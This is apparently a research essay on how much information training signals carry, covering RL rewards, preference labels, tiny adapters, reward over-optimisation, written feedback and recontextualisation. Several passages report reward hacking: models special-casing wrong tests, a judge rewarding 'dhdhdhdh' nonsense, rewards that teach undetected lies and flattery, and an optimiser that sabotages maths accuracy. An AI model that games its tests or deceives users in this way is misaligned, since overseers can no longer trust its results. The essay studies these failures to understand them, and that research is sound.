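A document can carry much more information than a label. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave and why. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) puts the length of that document at over 35,000 tokens.

Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that each token carries about 3 bits of information for most of pretraining, although it could carry up to 16. At 3 bits per token, the constitution carries about 105,000 bits (13 kilobytes), about as much information as 660,000 independent preference labels at 0.16 bits each.

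This estimate assumes that the constitution is as hard to predict as ordinary training text, but it may be easier to predict. The estimate also counts information in the exact wording, such as the choice of "wise" or "sensible", which probably makes little difference to how a model should behave. The constitution therefore contains less information about Anthropic's intentions than the estimated amount, though nobody knows how much less. Askell and colleagues expect the document to be unclear, underspecified or even contradictory in places.

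The information also has to get from the document into the model. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to create synthetic training data and to rank responses. A developer can generate millions of these rankings cheaply with a model, but they cannot contain more information about its writers' intentions than the document and the ranking model's prior knowledge do.

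A short instruction may also change a model in ways its writers didn't intend. Askell and colleagues give the example of a rule to always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics, even when this isn't in the person's interest. At 3 bits per token, such a rule takes a few dozen bits. They worry that a model trained on it might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping people. They present this as their current understanding and report no experiment on this rule, but if they are right, the number of bits in a message is a poor guide to how much it changes a model.

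### One bit per attempt

The narrowest channel in current training is probably the reward developers use to teach skills such as maths and programming. The model makes a complete attempt at a problem, called an episode, and a program checks the final answer. The reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely and the steps of failed attempts less likely. The reward carries at most one bit, however long the attempt, because it has only two possible values.

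The calculations below are about how efficiently models learn skills, not about alignment. A developer who rewards correct answers to maths problems already knows what a good result is and only has to get the model to produce it.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies the one-bit figure to a training run with about 10,000 maths problems and 32 attempts at each. The run delivers at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained on 5.3 million episodes. At one bit each, they deliver less than a megabyte.

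Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, described the problem to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He imagines a model that attempts a problem a hundred times and reaches the right answer in three of them. Training then reinforces every step in those three attempts, including wrong turns that the model later recovered from. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person would instead review the solution and work out which parts had gone well.

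In a separate essay, Patel points out that even one bit is usually too generous. The information depends on the pass rate p, which is the chance that the model gets the answer right:

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of 50%, an attempt carries one bit. At 1%, a success would carry 6.6 bits because it is so surprising, but it happens only once in a hundred attempts. Each failure carries about 0.014 bits, since the developer expected it. The average is 0.08 bits. Patel compares this with supervised learning, where the model sees the right answer and gains −log₂ p bits. For an answer that is one token long, the formulas give these values:

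| Pass rate | Bits from learning only whether the answer was right | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 16.6 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.014 |

Patel argues that the low pass rates matter most. On his reading of the scaling laws for language models, raising the pass rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about as much computing as raising it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A model trained from scratch would learn almost nothing from its rewards during most of that improvement. This is why developers pretrain a model before they use this method.

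Preference comparisons mostly avoid this problem. If both answers come from the same model, each is equally likely to win before anyone reads them, even if the model is bad at the task.

Ord divides the bit by the length of the attempt in tokens. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a difficult maths competition for school students, so it gained less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that an AI agent's long tasks on a computer take a million tokens per attempt. Pretraining provides about 3 bits per token, so he concludes that the newer kind of training provides between a thousand and a million times less information for the same amount of computing.

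Ord stresses that these figures are upper limits, because a model may not learn everything a signal contains. Developers could raise the limit by giving partial credit. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. He also accepts that some bits are more valuable than others, since whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, unlike the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. His best guess is that reinforcement learning can still teach narrow skills in great depth but will add less breadth than pretraining did.

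### Training with very few parameters

If rewards carry so few bits, a model should be able to store what it learns from them in very little space. Researchers can test this by limiting how much of the model can change.

The usual tool is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are arranged in large tables. LoRA freezes these tables and trains a small correction to each one, called an adapter. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the smallest standard adapter, called a rank-1 adapter, consists of one column and one row of 4,096 numbers each. Multiplying the column by the row gives a correction for all 16.8 million entries in the table, but training adjusts only 8,192 numbers.

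Thinking Machines trained Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and the harder MATH. Training a rank-1 adapter with about 3 million parameters reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion, within the noise in the results. In a larger experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-base, adapters of different sizes and full training progressed almost identically. Small adapters did fall behind when Thinking Machines trained models to imitate large collections of text, as expected from the bit counts.

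These results fit the one-bit estimate but do not test it closely. If each parameter takes 16 bits, the adapter's 3 million parameters can store 48 million bits. That is 150 times the 320,000 bits that the rewards could have carried by that estimate, so the adapter would have been large enough even if the estimate were far too low.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a table of weights W to

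W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vₙPₙ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the strongest patterns in W, and the P tables contain fixed random numbers. Training changes only v₁ to vₙ, which set how much each random mixture of these patterns contributes. Many weight tables can share the same v values, so the whole model may have only 13 trainable parameters.

Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from 76% to 91% when training 13 parameters, and to 95% when training 120. Supervised training on written solutions reached 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters. This comparison may exaggerate the advantage of reinforcement learning, because the supervised models did not train on their own outputs. Morris and colleagues note that the results might differ if they had.

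The size of the gain on GSM8K also depends on the baseline. In another of their tables, the same untrained model scores 88.2%, a figure they took from earlier work. That would leave a gain of less than four points. The results on harder tests, after training on harder problems, are more convincing:

| Parameters trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
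| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

On average, 13 parameters achieved about two thirds of the improvement from full training, and 196 achieved 87%.

This is a much tighter test than the rank-1 experiments. In the GSM8K run, the model went through 7,500 problems three times and made four attempts at each problem each time. The 90,000 rewards could have carried up to 90,000 bits. But the update needed only 13 parameters of 16 bits each, which can store 208 bits, less than a quarter of one per cent of that.

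The 208 bits are enough only because the rest of the model already exists. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may have had the necessary knowledge before training and mainly changed its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Their other results also suggest this. Larger models needed fewer parameters to get close to their best performance. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models and barely improved with fewer than five. One possible reason is that Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. They tested only maths and do not claim that the result applies to other subjects.

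*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) provides evidence from a wider range of tasks. The hypothesis is that pretraining gives a model nearly all of its abilities, and that later training mostly makes them easier to use. The paper measures how long a program has to be to get a given performance out of a model. For maths, translation and following instructions, a few kilobytes can be enough. Getting strong performance from a model that has only been pretrained often takes megabytes or gigabytes, but after further training less than a kilobyte is enough.

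Following instructions is closer to alignment than maths is, so this result counts somewhat against the narrow-channel explanation. However, a short program may still be hard to find. The 13-parameter adapter fits in 26 bytes, but the developers needed tens of thousands of answers checked by a program to find the right parameter values, and no program can check answers against human preferences.

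### Few bits in the right direction

In a July 2026 post that he labels speculative, the researcher Beren Millidge tries to explain why reinforcement learning works so well when its signal carries so little information. He at first agreed with arguments like Ord's, but reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps, which he says is basically impossible with pretraining.

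Millidge's explanation is that the two methods use their bits for different purposes. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting every word, and most of those words have little to do with whether it solves a particular problem. A reward for solving the problem provides far fewer bits, but all of them concern the result the developer wants. Patel similarly concedes in his essay that the bits from reinforcement learning, though fewer, are very valuable.

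As evidence, Millidge compares reinforcement learning with training a model to imitate its own successful attempts. Both methods use the model's own text, but imitation provides a signal on every token, so by a simple bit count it should work much better. Millidge says imitation does worse in practice. He gives no figures, but if he is right, this answers part of the objection to Morris and colleagues' comparison.

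He does not think the bit counts are wrong. A few bits can produce a large improvement only if the model is already close to the behaviour that earns the reward. Older programs that learned video games from scratch needed the equivalent of millions of hours of play, because they had to learn everything from rewards. Developers therefore often now add a "mid-training" stage, using examples that resemble the target task, so that the model succeeds often enough for rewards to be informative.

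In a footnote, Millidge assumes that the reward is perfectly specified and sets aside misspecification and alignment. Without that assumption, his argument becomes a reason to worry about flawed rewards. If a model solves 76% of its problems, a reward for right answers carries 0.80 bits per attempt. A reward for wrong answers carries the same amount of information, just as precisely targeted, but would train the model to fail.

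The same applies to subtler errors. Twenty-five labels that are each right 73% of the time carry at most about four bits of information. If their errors are independent, a majority vote still gives the right answer about 99% of the time for a single yes-or-no trait, such as whether comments should open with praise or criticism. But if the user wants criticism and the raters choose praise 73% of the time, the majority vote is wrong about 99% of the time. A pretrained model can already write both flattery and blunt criticism, so training it to produce either requires only a small change.

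Developers can get more information from each attempt by having another language model judge partial solutions, instead of checking only the final answer. Karpathy recalls a case in which the rewards from such a judge suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The model's solutions started sensibly but then turned into "dhdhdhdh", nonsense that the judge rated as certainly correct. Developers can add the string to the judge's training data as a wrong answer, but he expects the new judge to have other weaknesses. He thinks training against such a judge may work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000. This is an anecdote, but the failure is clearly one of reward, since the judge provided more information than checking only the answer would have.

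### Bits that come from people

Karpathy's straw and the narrow channel between people and models are different bottlenecks. In RLHF, information passes first from people to the reward model and then from the reward model to the language model. The second step can carry a lot of information. If the reward model scores a million answers and each score is a 32-bit number, the language model could receive up to 32 million bits. But if the reward model learned from 50,000 labels at 0.16 bits each, at most 8,000 of those bits came from the people who gave the labels.

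The rest can come only from the reward model's pretraining and from accidents of how it learned, like the judge's approval of "dhdhdhdh". Giving the language model more scores, or more detailed ones, therefore adds no information from people. A developer who counts only the bits in the second step will overestimate how much people have communicated.

Counting the bits that come from people can show that some goals are out of reach. Suppose a developer wants to learn which of 16 equally likely preferences about comments on business plans each of a million users has. That takes four bits per user, or four million bits in total, so 8,000 bits are enough for at most 2,000 users.

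A short request from the user can supply the four bits that the developer lacked, though. At about 3 bits per token, a ten-token request for short, plain comments that start with the problems carries around 30 bits. Whether the assistant then writes such comments depends on what its training rewarded.

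## Experiments that make human feedback larger or richer

If missing information is the main reason AI is hard to align, models should improve when people give more feedback about the same target, or when each judgement conveys more information. Several experiments have tested this, but their results can be hard to interpret because richer feedback often changes which behaviour training rewards as well as how much information people convey.

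### More comparisons

Researchers can measure how far a reward model departs from the target preference only if they know that preference. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always picking the one with the higher gold score, so the labels contained no errors. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models on up to 90,000 of these labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

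The gold score rose at first and then fell, even though the proxy score kept rising. With best-of-N sampling, the gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constant α measures how quickly answers improve at first, and β measures how strongly further optimisation pulls them back. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Halving β would double the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from tests with N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results of a test with N up to 60,000.

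More comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues checked whether larger datasets helped only because they involved more training steps. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially. This supports the narrow-channel explanation, since the extra steps helped only when they brought new information.

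The size of the proxy also mattered. Gao and colleagues trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the same 90,000 labels. With larger proxies, the gold score peaked higher and fell more slowly afterwards. The larger proxies must have made better use of the same labels, perhaps because they had learned more in pretraining.

The experiment fits both explanations. The language model got worse because it optimised a flawed reward, but the reward was flawed only because the proxy had learned imperfectly from a limited number of correct labels. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up omits a second source of error, the mismatch between people's labels and what they intend. More labels helped in this experiment partly because none of them was biased.

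Some developers now skip the reward model and train the language model directly on comparisons. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), treats β · log(p_new/p_start) as the answer's score and adjusts the model until preferred answers score higher. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds over-optimisation with these methods too. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also described how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not solve over-optimisation.

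### How quickly the returns diminish

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theory, a learner with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K can improve the average true value of its answers by no more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

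Here σ is the standard deviation of true value among answers, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given request. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the learner can do no better than pick the best of those. The logarithm appears for the same reason as in best-of-N sampling.

If p is 1 and K is large, 600 comparisons allow an improvement of at most 3.8σ, and 300,000 allow at most 5.2σ. Five hundred times as much feedback raises the limit by only 37%. Doubling the comparisons to 600,000 adds another 0.13σ.

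Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted shape with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, then measured the best gold score each proxy could reach on 128 new requests when choosing from up to 8,192 answers to each. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these scores, while a straight line in M explained only 57%. The same shape fitted the larger proxies, and it still fitted when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

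The experiment is good evidence that returns diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M itself explained 99.0% of the variation, about as well as the formula did. The theory also assumes that learning the value of one answer reveals nothing about any other, whereas the proxies were tested only on new requests and so could succeed only by generalising. Each extra batch of 300 comparisons also came with a new request, so the experiment does not show whether the proxies benefited from more labels or from a wider range of topics.

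The result is mixed for the narrow-channel explanation. More feedback of the same kind helps, as the explanation predicts. But while the number of bits grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, the benefit barely grows, so a developer who already has 300,000 comparisons would gain little by buying more. Aouad and colleagues did not use human labels or train a language model against the proxies, and they list both as future work.

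### Asking how much each choice matters

A comparison shows which answer is better but not how much better. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that without knowing how much better, it can be impossible to identify the best model, however many comparisons people provide.

Which of two models is better can depend on how much an organization values each kind of answer. Suppose one user asks an assistant to check the repayments on a loan, and another asks for a slogan. Model A gets the repayments right but writes a dull slogan, while model B gets the repayments wrong but writes a good slogan. A bank would value the correct repayments at 100 points and the better slogan at 1, so it should choose model A. An advertising agency whose accountant checks every figure might value the correct repayments at 1 point and the better slogan at 5, so it should choose model B.

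Both companies would label the answers identically, preferring A's repayments and B's slogan. Any training method that uses only these labels must therefore produce the same model for both, and one of them will get the wrong model. Collecting a million more labels of this kind would not help, because the companies would agree on those too.

Standard reward models infer how strongly people prefer an answer from how often they choose it. Whitfill and Slocum object that this would make correcting an obvious spelling mistake look as important as correcting dangerous medical advice, because people would almost always reject both. Most datasets also contain only one judgement of each pair of answers, so this frequency can't be measured.

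The theorem concerns comparisons between answers to the same request. A developer could still learn which of the two models the bank would rather use by asking it to choose once. So the problem is more the question asked than the format of the feedback, as it was with the comments that never opened with criticism.

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five labellers to state the most they would hypothetically pay to get the better of two answers rather than the worse one. The labellers went through more than 25,000 pairs. In one pair, responding to a question about common data structures, one answer consisted only of the error message "#NAME?", and the labeller valued the proper answer at 6.34. In another, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly but one was slightly more formal, and the labeller valued that difference at 0.13. The labellers reported that naming a price made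 each judgement take only about 6% to 10% longer.

To use the prices, Whitfill and Slocum changed DPO. Ordinary DPO only trains a model to score the preferred answer higher, while their version trains it to make the gap between the two answers' scores match the stated price. They first tested this in a deliberately simple setting, where labellers judged answers to three requests and then said which of two models they preferred overall. The models differed only on those requests. Across 401 cases, training on prices favoured a model that the labeller liked at least as much as the other 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on comparisons.

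In a second test, a reward model supplied the labels and also judged the results. Training on the size of each difference produced 50% more improvement than training on its direction alone, and did better after 2,000 steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. This is a clean test of the narrow-channel explanation, because the target was identical and the labels had no bias. But it overstates how well prices would work in practice, since real people cannot state the value of an answer so precisely.

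The last test used the human prices to train a chatbot with 7 billion parameters:

| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the labeller's choice | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests | 3.8% | 5.9% |

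The model trained on prices got more of the expensive choices right but did worse on style, and it did not get noticeably more choices right overall. Whitfill and Slocum wanted this shift, but it means that most of the benefit came from changing what training rewarded. The flawed-reward explanation fits this result just as well, because the original reward gave a better slogan the same weight as a correct repayment.

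The results also depend on how strongly training penalises drift from the starting model. When Whitfill and Slocum made this penalty ten times weaker, the model trained on prices agreed with 65% of choices, while the one trained on comparisons agreed with 50%. They report no significance tests for this part of the study, and their labellers agreed with one another only about 67% of the time on a small set of shared pairs.

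Prices can also make a biased reward worse. If people enjoy flattery enough to pay a lot for it, a model trained on their prices will learn to flatter more than one trained on their comparisons.

### Written feedback in place of scores

Written criticism can carry far more information than a single numerical score and can show which part of an answer is wrong. Most experiments with it measure skills such as maths, so they are more relevant to how efficiently models learn than to alignment.

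*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses written feedback to improve a system's instructions without changing the model. It runs the system on a few tasks and collects a score and a written report for each, such as an error message or a list of unmet requirements. A language model uses the reports to diagnose what went wrong and rewrite the instructions. If the new instructions score better on the same tasks, GEPA keeps them and tests them on more tasks.

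They compared this with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that changes the model's parameters and sees only scores. GRPO made 24,000 attempts at each kind of task, while GEPA made between about 1,800 and 7,100. With the open model Qwen3 8B, the results were:

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
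| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Other maths (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Getting help from another model while protecting private data (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks, with its largest leads on the two that involve searching documents. It led by 2.7 and 5.2 points on the last two tasks, which are the closest to alignment because they test whether a system respects a user's instructions and privacy. Even these tasks do not measure how well a system learns what a particular person wants, since the goal is the same for everyone.

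The comparison also changes several things at once, because GEPA receives both text and scores, edits instructions instead of parameters, and uses its own method of searching for good instructions. In another test by Agrawal and colleagues, GEPA improved the average result on four of the tasks by 12.4 points. A version that received the same kind of written feedback, but always revised the best instructions found so far, improved it by 6.1 points. GRPO improved it by only 2.3 points, so written feedback may well have helped, but much of GEPA's advantage came from the search.

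Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA with the goal reversed, to find instructions that would make a model fail at competition maths while still containing everything needed to solve the problems. GEPA added irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and the accuracy of GPT-5 Mini fell from 76% to 10%. The model mostly ended its responses with the placeholder for the answer instead of an answer. Rich feedback made GEPA good at raising whatever score it was given, which is what the flawed-reward explanation predicts.

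*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison, because its method changes the model's parameters, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. The model attempts a task, a judge writes a critique, and the model tries again after reading it. Users rarely want to write a critique before they get a good answer, so the aim is to improve the first attempt. Simply rewarding both attempts mostly taught the model to use critiques well, and its first attempts improved little.

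Song and colleagues propose two solutions. One trains the model to produce its improved second answer straight away, without the critique. The other trains it to predict the critique.

The first solution works only if training compares the second attempts with the right baseline. Reinforcement learning usually scores an answer by subtracting its group's average reward from its own. Suppose a quarter of first attempts are right, and critiques make every second attempt right. If the second attempts are compared with each other, each scores 1 − 1 = 0, and the model learns nothing. Song and colleagues therefore compare them with the average of the first attempts. Each then scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the model learns to write such answers on the first attempt.

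Both solutions beat ordinary reinforcement learning on logic puzzles, competition maths and creative writing. The gains in puzzles and maths are gains in skill. Creative writing is closer to a matter of preference, because no program can check whether a story is good. But even there, the model learns to imitate second answers based on their scores. Critiques help the model find high-scoring answers, but they don't change how answers are scored. If flattering stories score higher, critiques could help the model learn to flatter sooner.

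*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model on answers paired with the comments they received, instead of reducing each detailed comment to one number. The model learns what kind of answer goes with what kind of comment. But a developer still has to decide which comments the model should aim for, and choosing "warm and encouraging" may produce flattery even without a reward function.

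### Whether people can say what they want

In these experiments, researchers mostly assumed that people or judges could express the target if the format allowed it. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues doubt this assumption is safe. They argue that researchers have barely examined the human judgements on which alignment training depends. They list biased judgement and limited attention and throughput among the bottlenecks in human supervision, so they draw on both explanations.

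Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well people can put their preferences into words. They asked 267 American adults to make 13 choices, each between two lotteries, such as a certain prize and an 80% chance of a larger one. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their own choices while writing. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves. Real money depended on both their choices and the agents' decisions, so participants had a reason to write good instructions.

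Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the participant's 13 earlier choices and another copy the written instructions. They then checked how often each agent predicted the participant's new choices:

| What the agent received | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
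| The 13 choices | 74% |

The difference between choices and written instructions is small but statistically significant. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder questions or from those designed to reveal inconsistent preferences. Two choices from the easy questions were not enough, because almost everyone answers those the same way.

These results don't fit well with a simple version of the narrow-channel explanation. Thirteen choices between two options carry at most 13 bits, while the participants' instructions averaged 239 characters, or roughly 180 bits at about 3 bits per token. The instructions still worked slightly worse than the choices, because people did not include enough useful information about their preferences. Claude's own instructions worked better than the human ones. They were more than six times as long, but they could contain at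 most 13 bits about the participant because Claude had seen only the 13 choices.

Ellis and Huang conclude that the participants had trouble articulating their preferences, especially when their choices did not follow a simple rule. For example, some people prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but also prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second pair divides both chances by four, so under standard economic theory the preference should stay the same. Each inconsistency of this sort lowered the accuracy of the agent with written instructions by 4.1 percentage points, and that of the agent with past choices by 2.6. Among people with no such inconsistencies, the two agents did about equally well.

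Participants also misjudged which method worked better for them. Ellis and Huang asked them to decide whether an agent should receive their choices or their instructions. Among those for whom one method was better, only 56% picked it, which is not significantly better than chance. Those who relied on their instructions believed, on average, that the instructions worked better, but their choices actually did. So a developer who let users pick their own feedback channel could not count on them to pick the more informative one.

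An agent given both kinds of information has to decide which to trust when they conflict. In such cases, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49%. Ellis and Huang suggest that the companies' different training methods explain the difference.

Nobody trained a model on a reward in this experiment, so a flawed reward cannot explain why the instructions did worse. But the scoring may have favoured the agent that learned from past choices. Ellis and Huang counted a prediction as correct if it matched what the participant later chose, even if that choice was a mistake. Someone might write "always take the higher average payment", break that rule under pressure, and still prefer an agent that followed it. The agent that learned from past choices would score higher by copying the lapse. The test choices also closely resembled the earlier ones,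 and written instructions might do better in unfamiliar situations.

Experiments on teaching are more favourable to language. In *Show or Tell?* (2023), Theodore Sumers and colleagues had people teach a concept either in words or with examples. Words worked better for complex concepts, because the teacher could state a rule, such as one about shape and colour, that a learner who saw only examples had to work out. When the researchers hid those features from the teachers, teaching in words became much less effective, while teaching by example did not.

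The two studies are compatible because Sumers and colleagues told the teachers which rule to convey, while Ellis and Huang's participants first had to discover what rule, if any, described their own choices. Language is an excellent channel for preferences that people can already describe, but a few well-chosen questions may reveal more about those they can't.

### Ten bits per second

The speed at which people can communicate also matters, and Musk wants to increase it with brain implants. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. Fast typing, for example, reaches about this rate, because 120 words a minute is about ten characters a second and each character of ordinary English carries about one bit.

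This is well above Musk's estimate, mainly because he averages over a whole day. At 10 bits per second, someone active for 16 hours could produce 576,000 bits, or 72 kilobytes.

Preference labels carry far less information than people can express. A rater who spends a minute on each comparison could in principle express 600 bits, but a typical label conveys about 0.16. The 50,000 labels carry at most 8,000 bits, which one person could express in about 13 minutes. Letting raters type or speak could therefore widen the channel enormously before the speed of human output became the limit.

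Implants would help beyond that point only if the limit is in the hands and mouth. Zheng and Meister think it is in the brain, which takes in far more through the senses than it can act on and seems to handle one deliberate task at a time. They expect a person with an implant would still communicate at about 10 bits per second. If they are right, to help, an implant would have to pick up something other than deliberate messages, such as a reaction the person has not yet put into words.

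Developers would still have to interpret such a signal, because people can enjoy flattery without wanting it. A faster connection for deliberate messages would not have helped Ellis and Huang's participants much. They had as long as they liked to write their instructions and still left out much of what mattered.

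## Experiments that separate the reward from what the model is told

To separate the effect of the reward from the effect of what the model is told, some researchers have kept the reward fixed and changed only the text around it. Others have left out the reward, or kept it correct and changed the situations in which they tested the model.

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called recontextualisation. A language model answers under one prompt (the text it receives before it writes), and the developer then trains it as if it had given the same answer under a different prompt. Depending on which prompt is used for answering and which for training, the model can behave better than its flawed reward would suggest, or worse than its perfect labels would suggest.

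### Correct labels and more hacking

Members of the same team first tried the harmful direction. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simple programming problems, each with several tests, one of which expected a wrong result. The model could pass that test only by treating it as a special case instead of solving the problem properly, which the researchers counted as a hack.

They first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its code, and 28% of its answers were hacks. They sampled ten answers to each problem, kept honest ones, and used another language model as a judge to filter out remaining hacks. They then inspected the answers by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples, all with honest code.

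Next they trained one copy of the model on these examples with the original prompt and another without it, then tested both on new problems of the same kind. The copy trained with the prompt hacked less than it had before training. The copy trained without the prompt hacked significantly more, nearly as much as a model trained in the ordinary way on nothing but hacks. A commenter called this comparison misleading because the model trained only on hacks had been given the prompt that asked for them during training, so it may have learned only to follow instructions.

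The most obvious objection is that the labels covered only the code, while training also taught the model to imitate the reasoning that preceded it. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. This reasoning followed an instruction in the original prompt, so training on it without that prompt teaches the model to think about passing tests when nobody has asked it to. The researchers largely accept this explanation and conclude that developers may need to reward the right reasons as well as the right results.

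Another commenter suspected that the filter had removed the problems where hacking was most tempting, leaving only those unsuited to it. Sampling ten answers makes this less likely. If the model hacks a problem 90% of the time, ten independent attempts still include at least one honest answer 65% of the time. Mistakes by the judge are also unlikely to explain the effect, because the researchers first saw it in a version where the model chose between two ready-made solutions, which required no judge.

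They also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Training without the prompt raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked at high rates to begin with. A commenter suggested that a model that rarely hacks learns mainly to consider hacking, while one that already considers it learns mainly from the honest code. But every model hacked more after training without the prompt than with it.

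The simple version of the flawed-reward explanation predicts that correct labels will bring a large improvement, but here they did so only if the prompt matched. A defender could reply that the reward was still flawed, since it favoured suspicious reasoning as long as the code was honest. Training on the code alone would test this reply, but the researchers had not tried it. They also think this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack.

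### A flawed reward and a better result

In the helpful direction, the developer generates answers under a prompt that discourages some misbehaviour, scores them with the usual flawed reward, and trains the model as if the prompt had allowed or requested it. Either prompt can be neutral, as long as the training prompt is more permissive than the one used to generate the answers.

Azarbal and colleagues tested this with a reward that favoured undetected lies. They started with pairs of replies, one truthful and one deceptive, and ran a lie detector that caught 70% of the lies. An undetected lie scored 2, a truthful reply 1 and a detected lie −1. The reward model therefore learned to prefer the lie in about 30% of the pairs. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B against this reward model.

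Ordinary training raised the share of deceptive answers by up to 48.6 percentage points. When the researchers added the instruction "be honest to the user" while the model wrote its answers, then removed it before training on them, the share fell by 1.7 points. A stronger KL penalty could also prevent the increase in deception, but it hindered the rest of the model's intended learning.

They then corrected most of the flaw by using a detector that caught 95% of lies:

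| Training with the better detector | Deceptive answers | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 0.92 |
| Ordinary | 4.4% | 1.90 |
| Written under a neutral prompt, trained under "lie to the user" | 6.0% | 1.71 |

As the flawed-reward explanation predicts, a better reward improved behaviour with the same amount of feedback. Once the reward was good, swapping the prompt made behaviour slightly worse overall.

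In another experiment, the reward was the number of programming tests passed, and the first of three tests was always wrong. Ordinary training raised GPT-4.1-mini's hacking rate to about a third. The best result came from asking the model for general solutions when it wrote its answers, then training it on those answers as if the prompt had told it to do anything to pass. That model hacked in about 11% of cases and solved more than 53% of the problems correctly.

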